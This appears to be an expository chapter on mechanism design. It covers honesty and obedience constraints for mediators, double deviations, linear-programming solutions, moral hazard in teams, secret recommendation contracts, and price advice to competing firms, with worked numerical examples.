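*Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* adds private information and enforceable decisions to this setting. A principal, such as the owner of a corporation, makes some decisions directly and has to coordinate the managers and employees who make the rest. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, restate the model with finite sets. As before, $D_0$ contains the decisions the principal can enforce, and $D_i$ the actions that only player $i$ controls, which the principal cannot observe. Player $i$'s type is in a set $T_i$, and $p$ is the prior. The players' payoffs $u_i(d,t)$ and the principal's payoff $v(d,t)$ can depend on all the decisions $d=(d_0,d_1,\dots,d_n)$ and all the types $t$.

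A mediator with no stake in the outcome fits the same description, with $v$ representing what the mediator wants to promote, such as the players' total payoff.

In a direct mechanism, each player confidentially reports a type. The mediator then draws a complete list of decisions from a distribution $\pi(d_0,d_1,\dots,d_n\mid t)$ that depends on the reports, carries out $d_0$, and privately recommends $d_i$ to each player $i$. Finally the players choose their actions. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if, for every player $i$, every true type $t_i$, every report $r_i$ and every rule $\delta_i$ from recommendations to actions,

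$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_{d}\pi(d\mid t)\,u_i(d,t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_{d}\pi(d\mid r_i,t_{-i})\,u_i\big(d_{-i},\delta_i(d_i),t\big).$$

The left side is the player's expected utility from being honest and obedient when everyone else is. The right side is the player's expected utility from reporting $r_i$ and then taking the action $\delta_i(d_i)$ whenever the mediator recommends $d_i$. A player with two actions has four possible rules $\delta_i$: always obey, always do the opposite, always take the first action, or always take the second.

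A false report can help a player in more ways than it can under a BIC mechanism. Besides changing the enforced decision, it changes what the mediator tells the other players to do. It also changes what the player can learn from the recommendation they receive, since they know which report produced it.

Some mechanism always satisfies these inequalities. The mediator can fix any enforceable decision in advance, find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, and recommend the actions that the players would choose in that equilibrium. So a principal who can use a mediator at no cost can do at least as well as in that equilibrium, provided the players follow the recommendations.

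### Lying and then disobeying

Testing honesty and obedience separately would be simpler. One test would check that no player wants to lie, assuming everyone obeys, and the other would check that no player wants to disobey, assuming everyone has been honest. The honesty test would then be the BIC inequality again, with the recommended actions treated as if someone could enforce them.

A version of the training problem shows what goes wrong. Suppose the partner who stays on can train the staff thoroughly or quickly. A meticulous partner dislikes doing a job badly, so thorough training costs them 1 and quick training costs them 2. For a hurried partner, thorough training costs 4 and quick training costs 1. If the partner reports being meticulous, the plan pays them 5 and recommends thorough training. If they report being hurried, it pays them 3 and recommends quick training. Only the partner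 knows which training the staff receive.

| What the partner does | A meticulous partner gets | A hurried partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and obeys | 4 | 2 |
| Reports honestly, then disobeys | 3 | −1 |
| Lies, then obeys | 1 | 1 |
| Lies, then disobeys | 2 | **4** |

The plan passes both separate tests. Either partner would lose by lying if they then had to obey, and either would lose by disobeying after an honest report. But a hurried partner can double their payoff by claiming to be meticulous, collecting 5 and training the staff quickly. This combination of lying and disobeying is a *double deviation*.

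The separate tests would allow the payment for thorough training to be from 1 less to 3 more than the payment for quick training, but the full inequality requires the two payments to be equal. If a meticulous partner has another offer worth 3, the firm has to pay them at least 4 for thorough training, and it must then pay a hurried partner the same amount.

With only one player, one can repair the simpler approach by assuming that the player will choose their own best action after any report, and building that into the payoff. A hurried partner then values either contract at the payment minus 1. This doesn't work in general with several players, because a liar's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what the mediator has told them, and the mediator's messages are part of the plan being designed.

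Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2026), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, analyse a case with several players. Their examples include firms such as RealPage, which collects data on rental properties and sells price recommendations back to the market. In their model of price competition, each firm privately knows the strength $\theta_i$ of its own demand, and the platform knows the state $\omega$ of demand in the whole market. The platform asks each firm for $\theta_i$, charges a fee that can vary with the report, and recommends a price. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, it sells

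$$Q_i=\omega+\theta_i+r\sum_{j\ne i}p_j-\tfrac12 p_i ,$$

where $r$ is positive, so higher prices elsewhere bring it more customers. Costs are zero. The firm's best price is therefore $\omega+\theta_i+r\sum_{j\ne i}p_j$, with expected values in place of whatever it does not know.

Suppose a firm with demand $\theta_i$ reports $\theta_i'$. The platform recommends a price that would be best for a firm with demand $\theta_i'$. The firm's actual best price is $\theta_i-\theta_i'$ higher, so it can add this difference to the recommended price while its competitors still follow recommendations based on the false report.

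This puts a stricter limit on the plans the platform can use. Let $b$ be the average rise in a firm's recommended price when its reported demand rises by one unit. If firms had to follow the recommendations, suitable fees would keep them honest whenever $b\ge 0$. Because firms can disobey, honesty requires $b\ge 1$. The formulas that Bonatti and colleagues derive show that, for $b$ between 0 and 1, a firm that misreports its demand by $\Delta$ loses $b\Delta^2/2$ if it then obeys but gains $(1-b)\Delta^2/2$ if it adjusts its price. With $b=\tfrac12$ and a misreport of 2, the firm loses 1 if it obeys and gains 1 if it adjusts its price.

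Obedience also implies that, in this model, $b$ is at least 1 only if the competitors' recommended prices do not fall when the firm reports stronger demand. If they rise with the report, a firm that understates its demand lowers its competitors' prices and loses customers to them, which offsets the advantage of lying. Without fees that vary with the report, the platform cannot make one firm's report affect another's price on average, and can only give the firms information about the common state $\omega$. A mediator who can enforce even a small set of payments may therefore coordinate people in ways that are impossible through talk alone.

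According to *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022), separate tests are enough when types are independent and each player's payoff is their own type multiplied by something that depends only on how the game turns out. The type then measures how much the player cares about the result, without changing which action is best. If a player who cares a lot claims to care little, the action recommended to them is still the best one available, so they have no reason to disobey after lying. In the training example, by contrast, the better action differs between the two types.

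### What the model covers

Several theories that economists developed separately are special cases of the 1982 model in which $D_0$, each $D_i$ or each $T_i$ has only one element.

| Enforceable decisions | Private actions | Private types | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | BIC mechanism |
| Yes | Yes | No | Contract under pure moral hazard |
| No | Yes | No | Correlated equilibrium |
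| No | Yes | Yes | Communication equilibrium |

If the players control nothing after they report, the rules $\delta_i$ drop out of the inequality. If $d_0$ also consists of a decision and a list of payments, the result is the BIC inequality. If each player has only one type and the mediator can enforce nothing, the reports drop out instead, leaving only the obedience condition for a correlated equilibrium.

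A *communication equilibrium* extends correlated equilibrium to players with private types. The players report their types to a mediator, who recommends actions but does not enforce them, and it is an equilibrium for the players to report honestly and follow the recommendations. Françoise Forges and Myerson each set out the concept in 1986. Forges and colleagues point out that the 1982 article already contained it implicitly.

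At the ungated bridge, if a camera showed the adviser which drivers were urgent, sending the more urgent one first would achieve the first best. An adviser who has to ask the drivers cannot use that rule, because it gives relaxed drivers a reason to lie.

Milchtaich (2013), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, makes the same distinction. In his usage, a correlated equilibrium with private types requires only that an outside source send messages to the players. These messages can reflect the types because the same conditions affect both, as when recent weather affects both a farmer's asking price and the supply from other farms. A communication equilibrium also requires the players to send messages, so it must give them a reason to tell the truth.

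A mediator may have to randomise to keep players honest. In an example that Milchtaich takes from Dino Gerardi, two players have two types each, but one of the four combinations cannot occur. A third player acts. The plan assigns a single action to each combination that can occur, but any mechanism that keeps the first two players honest still has to randomise. In a direct mechanism, this can only happen after two reports that cannot both be true. The mediator then knows that somebody has lied but not who, and a fixed response would give one of the two players a reason to lie.

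Another of Myerson's examples shows why it helps to recommend one action at a time. A player starts with even odds about the other's type. The recommended action is a clue that raises the probability of one type to 0.6, and the player still wants to obey. If the mediator instead sent a plan that named an action for each type the player might have, the message would not depend on the player's own type. When both actions were the same, the player would have two clues instead of one, which would raise the probability to about 0.69, and the player would prefer to disobey. A mediator who knows the player's type can avoid this by recommending only the action for that type.

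The model also covers cases where the mediator knows something that the players do not. Forges and colleagues handle these by adding a player who stands for nature. This player knows the state of the world, takes no action and gets the same payoff whatever happens, so it may as well report honestly. If the other players have no private information, the mediator only has to decide what to tell them. This is the subject of *information design*, which Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe as the problem of influencing players through information when the designer cannot change outcomes. The incentive constraint then reduces to what Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, calls the obedience principle, which says that the designer need only tell players what to do "in such a way that they would be willing to obey".

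This breadth is the main reason to treat recommending actions as the general model. A theory of enforced outcomes cannot represent the hurried partner's quick training or the private recommendations that raise both players' payoffs to 3.33. But the 1982 model is this general because it assumes very little about payoffs, so it yields fewer formulas. Groves payments and the Myerson-Satterthwaite subsidy require that payoffs be quasi-linear and that no one acts later. When people do act later, the incentive inequalities are often the only conditions available, so it matters whether one can solve them.

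### A linear program

When the sets are finite, finding the best incentive-compatible mechanism is a *linear program*, which computers solve routinely. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(d\mid t)$, which are never squared or multiplied together in the incentive constraints or the principal's expected payoff. A best mechanism always exists because the set of incentive-compatible mechanisms is closed, bounded and non-empty.

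For the ungated bridge, the program has 16 unknowns, which are the probabilities of four pairs of actions for each of four pairs of types. A driver of a given type can make either of two reports and follow any of four rules for acting on the recommendation, which gives eight combinations. One is to be honest and obedient, and the mechanism must deter the other seven. With two drivers and two types each, that makes 28 incentive constraints.

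A player with ten actions has $10^{10}$ rules for disobeying, but the program does not need to list them all, because a liar can choose the best response to each recommendation separately. For each true type, report and recommendation, the program includes a variable that must be at least as large as the payoff from each of the ten actions, weighted by the chance of hearing that recommendation. The sum of these variables must not exceed the payoff from honesty and obedience. This takes 101 inequalities for each pair of a true type and a report. A large number of players is harder to handle, because the plan must cover every combination of types and actions. Ten players with two types and two actions each already require more than a million probabilities.

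The solution of a linear program also comes with a price for each constraint, which measures how much the objective would improve if one relaxed the constraint slightly. Myerson uses these prices to explain the mediator's choices. For a game without private types, let $\lambda_i$ be the weight that the mediator gives to player $i$, and let $\beta_i(e_i\mid d_i)$ be the price of stopping $i$ from doing $e_i$ when the recommendation is $d_i$. Player $i$'s *virtual utility* is

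$$v_i(d)=\lambda_i u_i(d)+\sum_{e_i}\beta_i(e_i\mid d_i)\,\big[u_i(d)-u_i(d_{-i},e_i)\big].$$

It exaggerates the difference between obeying and giving in to temptation. The best plan uses only those action profiles that maximise the players' total virtual utility. In the game with payoffs (4, 4) at bottom-left, both weights are 1, and the price is 2/3 for each of the two tempting deviations, from "bottom" to "top" and from "left" to "right". The virtual payoffs are then:

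| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1.67 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3.33, 3.33 | 1.67, 5 |

Bottom-left has the largest total real payoff, so a mediator who went by real payoffs would always choose it. The three non-zero cells all have a total virtual payoff of 6.67, because bottom-left loses value for tempting players to disobey, while the other two gain value for making obedience easier to secure. The mediator is therefore indifferent among the three and can mix them in any proportions that keep the players obedient.

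### Convex decisions

The finite model leaves out many ordinary decisions, such as setting a wage, which can be any amount of money, or writing a contract with a different payment for each result. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to a principal whose strategy $x$ can come from any closed convex set, where convex means that the set contains every average of its members. There is a single agent, with finitely many types and actions, who sees $x$ before acting. The agent's payoff must be linear in $x$ (apart from a constant), and the principal's payoff must be concave in $x$, so that the principal likes an average of two strategies at least as much as a gamble between them.

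They prove that the principal needs only one strategy for each pair of a reported type and a recommended action. If the principal would have tossed a coin between two contracts after a given report and recommendation, it can offer their average instead. An honest and obedient agent expects the same payoff as before, because the agent's payoff is linear. A dishonest agent can no longer wait to see which contract comes up and choose an action to suit it, so lying becomes no more attractive. The principal does at least as well, because its payoff is concave. The argument fails for indivisible decisions, such as which licence to grant, because two licences can't be averaged.

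The principal now has to choose both the probability of each recommendation and the strategy $x$ that goes with it. The program multiplies these two unknowns together, so it is no longer linear or even convex. Gan and colleagues treat the product as a single variable, which makes the problem convex. They give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of types, the number of actions and the dimension of $x$.

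An exact optimum may not exist if $x$ is unbounded. In some contract problems, the principal offers a very large payment with a very small probability, and can always do slightly better by making the payment larger and the probability smaller. The algorithm then finds a plan whose value is as close to the supremum as desired. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* gives general conditions under which an optimum exists, and its proof relies on letting the principal randomise.

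Three well-known problems fit this extended model:

- **Contracts.** The strategy $x$ is a list of payments, one for each result that the agent's hidden effort might produce.
- **Persuasion.** The strategy $x$ is the belief about the world that the principal's message leaves the agent with. The beliefs must average out to the agent's prior belief, which is an extra constraint that the model can accommodate.
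- **Stackelberg games.** A leader commits to a randomised strategy $x$ before a follower moves, as when a security service commits to a pattern of patrols.

In all three, researchers had often studied simpler plans, in which the principal offers everyone the same terms or makes no recommendations. Such plans are easier to describe but can be much harder to optimise. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum when the principal must offer one contract to every type, or a menu with one fixed contract per type. The same is true when a persuader must send the same message to every type. In a Stackelberg game with $k$ types of follower, again unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than $1/k$ of the optimum. In each case the difficulty disappears if the principal can ask for the agent's type and use a randomised plan that recommends an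 action.

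## When recommendations lead to efficient outcomes

One has to solve the linear program separately for each game, and the solution does not explain why one mediator reaches the first best while another achieves nothing. Much of the difference depends on how closely the players' interests align, and most of the rest depends on what the mediator can enforce and what it has to learn from the players.

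### Shared interests and dominated actions

Suppose the two drivers at the ungated bridge work for the same ambulance service and care only about their total payoff. The adviser asks how urgent each trip is, sends the more urgent driver first, and tosses a coin if the reports match. A lie could only send the less urgent driver first, and disobedience would cause a jam or leave both drivers waiting. Since neither lying nor disobeying can raise the total, honesty and obedience form an equilibrium. The total then averages 8.5, which is the first best.

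The same argument applies to any game in which every player wants to maximise what the mediator maximises. If a player lies, disobeys or does both, the result is another way of matching actions to types, and no such way does better than the optimal plan. The drivers still need the adviser, because neither knows how urgent the other's trip is. Without the adviser, they could do no better than always letting the same driver go first, which gives an average of 7.

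Recommendations do not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the obedience inequality for the recommendation "cooperate", every term is a probability multiplied by −1, so the inequality holds only if the mediator never recommends cooperation. The same reasoning rules out recommending any strictly dominated action, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Keeping the recommendations private does not help, because cooperating is worse for a player whatever they believe about the other.

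A mediator who could enforce a fine of more than 1 for defecting would get both players to cooperate and would never have to collect the fine. (Players might also agree to let the mediator move for them, which is a different kind of scheme.) But the fine requires someone to observe what the players do, and often people can observe only the result, which also depends on luck.

### The price of a manager's obedience

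In Myerson's example of the investment project, diligence raises the chance of success from a quarter to a half but costs the manager private benefits worth 30. Investors could not profitably fund a manager with no wealth to forfeit. Now suppose the manager puts up collateral worth $A$ and loses it if the project fails. If the project succeeds, the manager gets the collateral back and a payment $w$. Diligence is worthwhile if

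$$\tfrac12 w-\tfrac12 A\;\ge\;30+\tfrac14 w-\tfrac34 A,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w\ge 120-A .$$

At the lowest such payment, a diligent manager expects to gain $\tfrac12(120-A)-\tfrac12A=60-A$. Economists call this gain a *rent* because it is more than the manager would need to take part. The project's expected surplus is 20, so the investors are left with $20-(60-A)=A-40$. They gain only if the manager can put up more than 40 in collateral. Once the collateral reaches 60, the rent disappears and the investors can keep the whole surplus.

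| Collateral | Payment for success | Manager's rent | Investors' expected profit | Investors' profit if they can also punish failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 60 | −40 | −10 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last column, the investors can also threaten a punishment, such as prison, that hurts the manager without benefiting anyone else. They then pay 60 for success and choose a punishment that brings the manager's total loss from failure to 60. This removes the rent, but a diligent manager still fails half the time, so the scheme often inflicts pointless harm. Hiring a manager without collateral remains unprofitable unless the investors can also force the manager to take the job. In that case they could pay nothing, threaten a punishment as bad as losing 120, and keep the surplus of 20.

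Myerson applies this to the old argument about socialism. If nobody in an egalitarian society owns enough to post collateral, the state must either let managers keep a large share of the profits or coerce them. He suggests that Soviet industrialisation may have required a privileged managerial elite or forced labour for this reason. The model has only one project and one temptation, so it is weak evidence about Soviet history. But it shows that the distribution of wealth can determine whether a worthwhile project goes ahead, much as the ownership of an object determined whether two traders could trade efficiently.

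### Teams that share their output

The investors can tell whose project failed, but when several people produce something together, no one can tell from a poor result who slacked. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that such a team cannot get efficient effort from its members just by dividing its output among them.

Strausz (2010), in *Mediated Contracts and Mechanism Design*, gives a simple case in which two partners choose efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$ and produce $e_1+e_2$. Effort $e$ costs the partner who makes it $e^2/2$. Efficiency requires an effort of 1 from each, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. If the partners split the output equally, each receives half of what an extra unit of their effort produces, and so chooses an effort of ½. The surplus falls from 1 to ¾.

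No other way of sharing the output solves the problem. Suppose both partners are working efficiently and one cuts effort from 1 to 0.9. Output falls from 2 to 1.9, and the slacker saves 0.095. The drop in output must therefore reduce the slacker's pay by at least 0.095 to deter this. But either partner could have caused the drop, so the pay of both must fall by that much, for a total of at least 0.19. If the partners always divide exactly what they produce, their total pay falls by only 0.1.

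*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof for $n$ members. It assumes that output is a strictly increasing, concave and differentiable function of their efforts, that each member's payoff is money minus a convex cost of effort, and that efficiency requires some effort from everyone. At the efficient point, each member's marginal cost of effort equals what that effort adds to output, so a member who slacks just enough to reduce output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ saves almost $\varepsilon$. Deterring all $n$ members would require cutting their total pay by almost $n\varepsilon$, but there is only $\varepsilon$ less output to share. Since the proof compares only two levels of output, it also covers sharing rules with sudden jumps.

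The team can escape the result if it is willing to give up some of its output. In the two-person case, let each partner receive 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. Each then prefers to make the full effort if the other does. But if output is 1.9, somebody has to take all of it away from the partners. Holmstrom concluded that this gives an outside owner a role, and that firms which partly separate ownership from labour should have an advantage over partnerships. But such an owner profits from any shortfall, and so has a reason to cause one.

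### Secret recommendations

A partnership with no outside owner can also come close to efficiency by having a mediator vary its recommendations and making the partners' pay depend on what it recommended, as Obara and Rahman (2006) show in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*. They credit Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews with showing in 1993 that partners can sometimes approach efficiency by randomising their efforts, if output is an exact function of effort. This may not work when luck also affects output. In 1986, Roy Radner and colleagues described a team in which no balanced payments based on output alone can induce even approximately efficient effort.

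Suppose a firm earns 10 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 0.8 if both partners work, 0.5 if one works and 0.2 if neither does. Working costs a partner 2 and adds 3 to the firm's expected earnings, so both should work, for a total surplus of 4. A partner's *stake* is the difference between their pay in a good year and in a bad one. Working raises the chance of a good year by 0.3, so a partner works only if their stake is at least 2/0.3, or about 6.67. But the two stakes must add up to 10, so at most one partner will work. The surplus is then 3.

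The mediator usually tells both partners to work, but occasionally it secretly tells one of them to rest. Nobody is paid in a bad year. In a good year, the payments are as follows.

| Mediator's recommendation | Probability | Partner 1 receives | Partner 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Partner 1 works, partner 2 rests | 5% | 40 | −30 |
| Partner 1 rests, partner 2 works | 5% | −30 | 40 |

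A partner who hears "work" knows there is a 1-in-19 chance that the other has heard "rest", so the expected stake is $(18\times5+40)/19=6.84$, which is just enough to make working worthwhile. A partner who hears "rest" will have to pay 30 in a good year, so does not want to make one more likely. Both partners obey, the payments always add up to the firm's earnings, and the surplus averages 3.9.

Each partner's stake still averages 5 across all the recommendations. The plan makes the stake larger when the partner has to work and strongly negative when the partner has to rest. It also keeps the partners from knowing exactly how large the stake is. If they compared recommendations and found that both had heard "work", each would know that their stake was only 5. Both would then slack and get 1 each instead of 2.

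Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, call the condition behind such schemes *attributability*. For every way of disobeying that would otherwise be profitable, the group must have some behaviour under which the evidence statistically identifies someone as innocent. When both partners are supposed to work, slacking by either lowers the chance of a good year from 0.8 to 0.5, so the results can't show that either is innocent. When partner 2 is supposed to rest, the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if partner 1 slacks and rises to 0.8 if partner 2 works. More bad years than expected then show that partner 2 is innocent, and more good years than expected show that partner 1 is.

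The team must be able to identify an innocent member because its budget has to balance. If a suspect pays a penalty, another member must receive it, and the recipient must not be someone who could have caused the same evidence by disobeying. If the team can send money outside, it only needs to detect disobedience. According to Obara and Rahman, each member's disobedience must then change the distribution of results under at least one pattern of behaviour by the others. They describe both conditions as weak and generic, meaning they hold in all but exceptional cases.

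The scheme is less practical than these conditions suggest. To raise the surplus from 3.9 to 3.99, the mediator would recommend rest only 1 per cent of the time, and the resting partner would then have to pay about 327 in a good year, even though the firm earns at most 10. Strausz points out that payments in his own version vary without limit as the scheme approaches efficiency, so it is unclear whether it would work for people who dislike risk. The partners must also stay bound by the scheme after hearing "rest", even though a partner who hears it in the example above expects to lose 15.

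Secret recommendations can also keep a monitor honest. In an example from Obara and Rahman, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to check the till against the bills each night. Sometimes she secretly takes money from the till. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to do the count to know which report will earn his wage.

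A similar scheme works when a supervisor must watch and report on a worker. Suppose watching costs the supervisor 1, and the mediator secretly tells the worker to be idle one time in ten. The supervisor receives 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. Watching earns an average of 2, while guessing either way without watching earns an average of 1, so the extra earnings from watching just cover its cost. But the worker could tell the supervisor what the mediator told him, and both could then avoid the effort at the employer's expense. Obara and Rahman acknowledge that their contracts are open to this collusion.

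### Correlating pay with advice

Strausz (2012) proved, in the journal version of his paper, that the framework of these contracts, in which pay depends on the recommendations as well as on the result, is equivalent to Myerson's 1982 model once the contracts may also depend on a purely random signal. Myerson's mediator draws the enforceable decision and the recommendations together. In the partnership, the enforceable decision is a schedule of each partner's pay in good and bad years. The mediator draws one row of the table, tells each partner only "work" or "rest", and reveals the schedule after the year ends. Alternatively, the partners could keep their recommendations on slips of paper and produce them when they divide the earnings.

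The two draws have to be correlated. If the mediator chose the schedule independently of its advice, the partners' expected stakes would again add up to 10, and at most one of them would work. According to Strausz, economists had overlooked how important this correlation is for optimal contracts.

The random signal makes no difference to people who are indifferent to risk, because the contract can replace a random payment with its average, but the signal can matter to people who dislike risk. Strausz cites Rasmusen (1987) for the result that teams of risk-averse people can achieve efficiency under the threat of random payments that apply only if someone slacks. A contract that sets one definite payment for each result and set of recommendations cannot include such a threat.

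### Guarantees for a class of games

In the partnership, the mediator can use payments of any size. In *The power of mediators*, Fujii (2025) asks how much efficiency is possible with advice alone in games where extra effort has diminishing benefits. Examples include volunteers choosing tasks and companies choosing where to open shops. Total welfare in these games is *submodular*, which means that an action adds less to it the more actions others have already taken.

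Fujii uses two standard measures. The *price of anarchy* is the expected welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the first best, or optimum. It applies when the players may settle on a bad equilibrium or the mediator may want a bad result. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, and it applies when a well-meaning mediator can choose the equilibrium.

The results on worst equilibria hold for *valid utility games*, in which each player gets at least what their action adds to welfare and the payoffs add up to no more than total welfare. Those on best equilibria hold for the narrower class of *basic utility games*, in which each player gets exactly what their action adds. The table gives the lowest ratio over all $n$-player games in the relevant class.

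| Equilibrium | Independent types | Correlated types |
|---|---|---|
| Worst, without a mediator | 1/2 | of order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Worst, when the mediator asks for types | 1/2 | of order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Worst, when the mediator already knows types | between 0.316 and 0.441 | of order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Best, without a mediator | $1-1/e\approx0.632$ | of order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Best, when the mediator asks for types | at most 4/5 | at most 4/5 |
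| Best, when the mediator already knows types | 1 | 1 |

The proof of the one-half guarantee uses a double deviation. In any communication equilibrium, a player could draw types for everyone from the prior and report the one drawn for themselves. The player could then ignore the recommendation and take the action that the optimal plan assigns to their real type together with the types drawn for the others. If types are independent, this deviation gives the player at least what that action would add to welfare. Because a player's action adds less to welfare when others do more, the players' contributions sum to at least $W^*-W$, where $W^*$ is the optimal welfare and $W$ is the equilibrium welfare. No player gains by deviating, so $W\ge W^*-W$, and $W$ is at least half of $W^*$.

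Having to ask for types can therefore protect the players. In one of Fujii's examples, half the players are each stuck at a random site, and the other half can go anywhere and take the whole payoff of any site they share with a stuck player. A malicious mediator who knows where the stuck players are can send each free player to one of their sites. The free players have no reason to refuse, and welfare falls to about 44 per cent of the optimum. If the mediator had to ask, the stuck players would lie about where they were to avoid losing their payoffs.

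A well-meaning mediator is at a disadvantage when it has to ask the players for their private information. In the example behind the figure of 4/5, village A has 200 patients, village B has 100 and village C has 1. One mobile clinic is stuck in A or C with equal probability, and only its driver knows which. A second clinic can serve A and C together, or B alone. Each driver's pay equals the number of patients who would otherwise go untreated.

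If the first clinic is in A, the second should go to B, and together they treat 300 patients. If the first is in C, the second should serve A and C, and they treat 201. The optimum averages 250.5. But the first driver earns nothing when the second clinic covers the same village, so the first driver wants the second clinic to go to B and will report whatever sends it there. The mediator's advice therefore cannot depend on the report. Without useful advice, the second driver expects to add 100.5 patients by serving A and C but only 100 by going to B, so the second driver serves A and C and the total is always 201. This is 80.2 per cent of the optimum, and the ratio approaches 4/5 as village C becomes smaller. If the mediator could track the first clinic, the mediator could recommend the optimal trip, and the second driver would obey.

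Without a mediator, the loss comes from lack of information. In a basic utility game, the best plan that bases each player's action only on their own type is already an equilibrium, so the players would follow it without being told to. The worst case for such plans has $n$ volunteers and $n$ tasks, where each volunteer can do only a small random selection of the tasks. Someone who knew all the selections could assign almost everyone a different task. Volunteers who know only their own selections will sometimes choose the same task, and as $n$ grows, the share of tasks left undone approaches $1/e$, or about 37 per cent.

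When types are correlated, players who cannot communicate can do much worse. In Fujii's construction, the players' types are identical except in one respect. Players who knew which respect it was could spread out perfectly, but nobody can tell from their own type alone. With $n$ players, the best plan without communication then achieves at most $2/\sqrt n$ of the optimum, which is 20 per cent for 100 players and 2 per cent for 10,000.

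Fujii did not determine the exact guarantee that a mediator who has to ask players for their types can achieve in a basic utility game. With independent types, the guarantee is at most 0.8, and it is at least 0.632 because the mediator can always reproduce the equilibrium that the players would reach without it.

### Recommending prices to competing firms

Advice based on reports made no difference in the mobile clinics example. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, work out when such advice makes no difference in another class of games, which includes price competition. They call communication *informative* if it leads to an outcome other than the one the players would reach without it.

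Their games have $n$ players with independent types $\theta_i$ drawn from the same distribution. If $a_i$ is player $i$'s action and $S_i$ is the sum of the others' actions, player $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i=\big(\alpha+\phi\theta_i+\rho S_i-\tfrac12a_i\big)a_i+(\beta+\psi\theta_i)S_i+g(\theta_i),$$

where $\rho$ is positive but less than $1/(n-1)$. The best action is $\alpha+\phi\theta_i+\rho S_i$, with the expected value in place of $S_i$ when the player does not know it. Players therefore want to do more when they expect the others to do more. The number $\phi$ measures how a player's type affects the action they prefer, and $\psi$ measures how it changes the direct benefit they get from the others' actions.

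A player who reports $\hat\theta_i$ and then responds as well as possible to the recommendation expects

$$V\big(\theta_i,\bar S(\hat\theta_i)\big)+\tfrac12\sigma^2(\hat\theta_i),$$

apart from $g(\theta_i)$, which no report can change. Here $\bar S(\hat\theta_i)$ is what the others will do on average after this report, and $V$ is the payoff from the best response to that average. The second term is half the variance of the recommendations that follow the report. It measures the value of information, since recommendations that vary more tell the player more about what the others are doing.

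The value of the information depends on the report but not on the player's true type, so the mediator can use it much as other mechanisms use money. It can give the player more informative advice after reports that lead the others to behave less favourably towards the player. But the mediator can offer only a limited amount of information, because it must come from recommendations that the others are willing to follow.

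Whether this works depends first on the signs of $\phi$ and $\rho\phi+\psi$. The second sign shows whether higher types gain more or less than lower types when the others raise their actions. If the signs are opposite, informative communication is impossible, whatever the distribution of types. Otherwise it is possible for some distributions.

Suppose firms choose prices and firm $i$ sells $D+d_i-\tfrac12p_i+r\sum_{j\ne i}p_j$ units, each of which costs $C+c_i$ to produce. If each firm privately knows its own cost $c_i$, then $\phi=\tfrac12$ and $\rho\phi+\psi=-\tfrac12r$, which have opposite signs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, but it gains less when competitors raise their prices, because it earns a smaller margin on the customers they lose. Obedience requires that competitors' prices not be lower on average after reports of high costs. Honesty requires that they not be higher,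 because low-cost firms gain more from high competitors' prices and would otherwise report high costs. Both can hold only if competitors' expected prices do not depend on the report, so the advice has no information to convey. Dai and Merotto note that even payments that vary with the reports would not help.

If each firm privately knows its own demand $d_i$ instead, then $\phi=1$ and $\rho\phi+\psi=r$. Firms with strong demand want to charge more and also gain more from competitors' high prices, so honesty and obedience no longer conflict in this way. All firms still want their competitors to charge more, however, and so are tempted to overstate their demand. If demand is high enough to keep every recommended price at or above cost, informative communication is possible exactly when

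$$\mu-\theta_L>\frac{2D+\big(2r(n-1)-1\big)C+2\mu}{3-2r(n-1)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the private demand shocks and $\theta_L$ is the lowest.

With two firms, $r=\tfrac14$, a common cost of 4, and demand shocks between −1 and 1 that average zero, $D$ must be at least 2 to satisfy the pricing condition and below 2.25 for communication to be informative. Communication is thus possible only in a narrow range of cases. Stronger common demand or a lower common cost rules it out because wider margins make high prices from competitors more attractive to each firm. Communication is also harder with more firms or stronger links between their prices.

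When the condition holds, a simple mechanism is enough. Each firm reports whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If all the reports are low, the mediator sometimes announces this. In all other cases, it sends a standard message that reveals less. If a firm reports low, its competitors charge less on average, but it sometimes learns that every firm's demand is weak and can adjust its own price. If it reports high, its competitors charge more on average, but it learns nothing. The firm with the weakest demand gains the least from competitors' high prices, so it is the easiest to persuade to report low. The mechanism fails if even that firm would rather report high.

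Whenever informative communication is possible, some version of it makes every type of every firm strictly better off than no communication. This comparison counts only the firms' gains and leaves out their customers. The firms still earn less than they could if the mediator already knew their types. In the private-demand case, their total profit would be highest if every firm learned all the private information. But each firm would then receive equally useful information whatever it reported, so the mediator would have no way to reward honesty.

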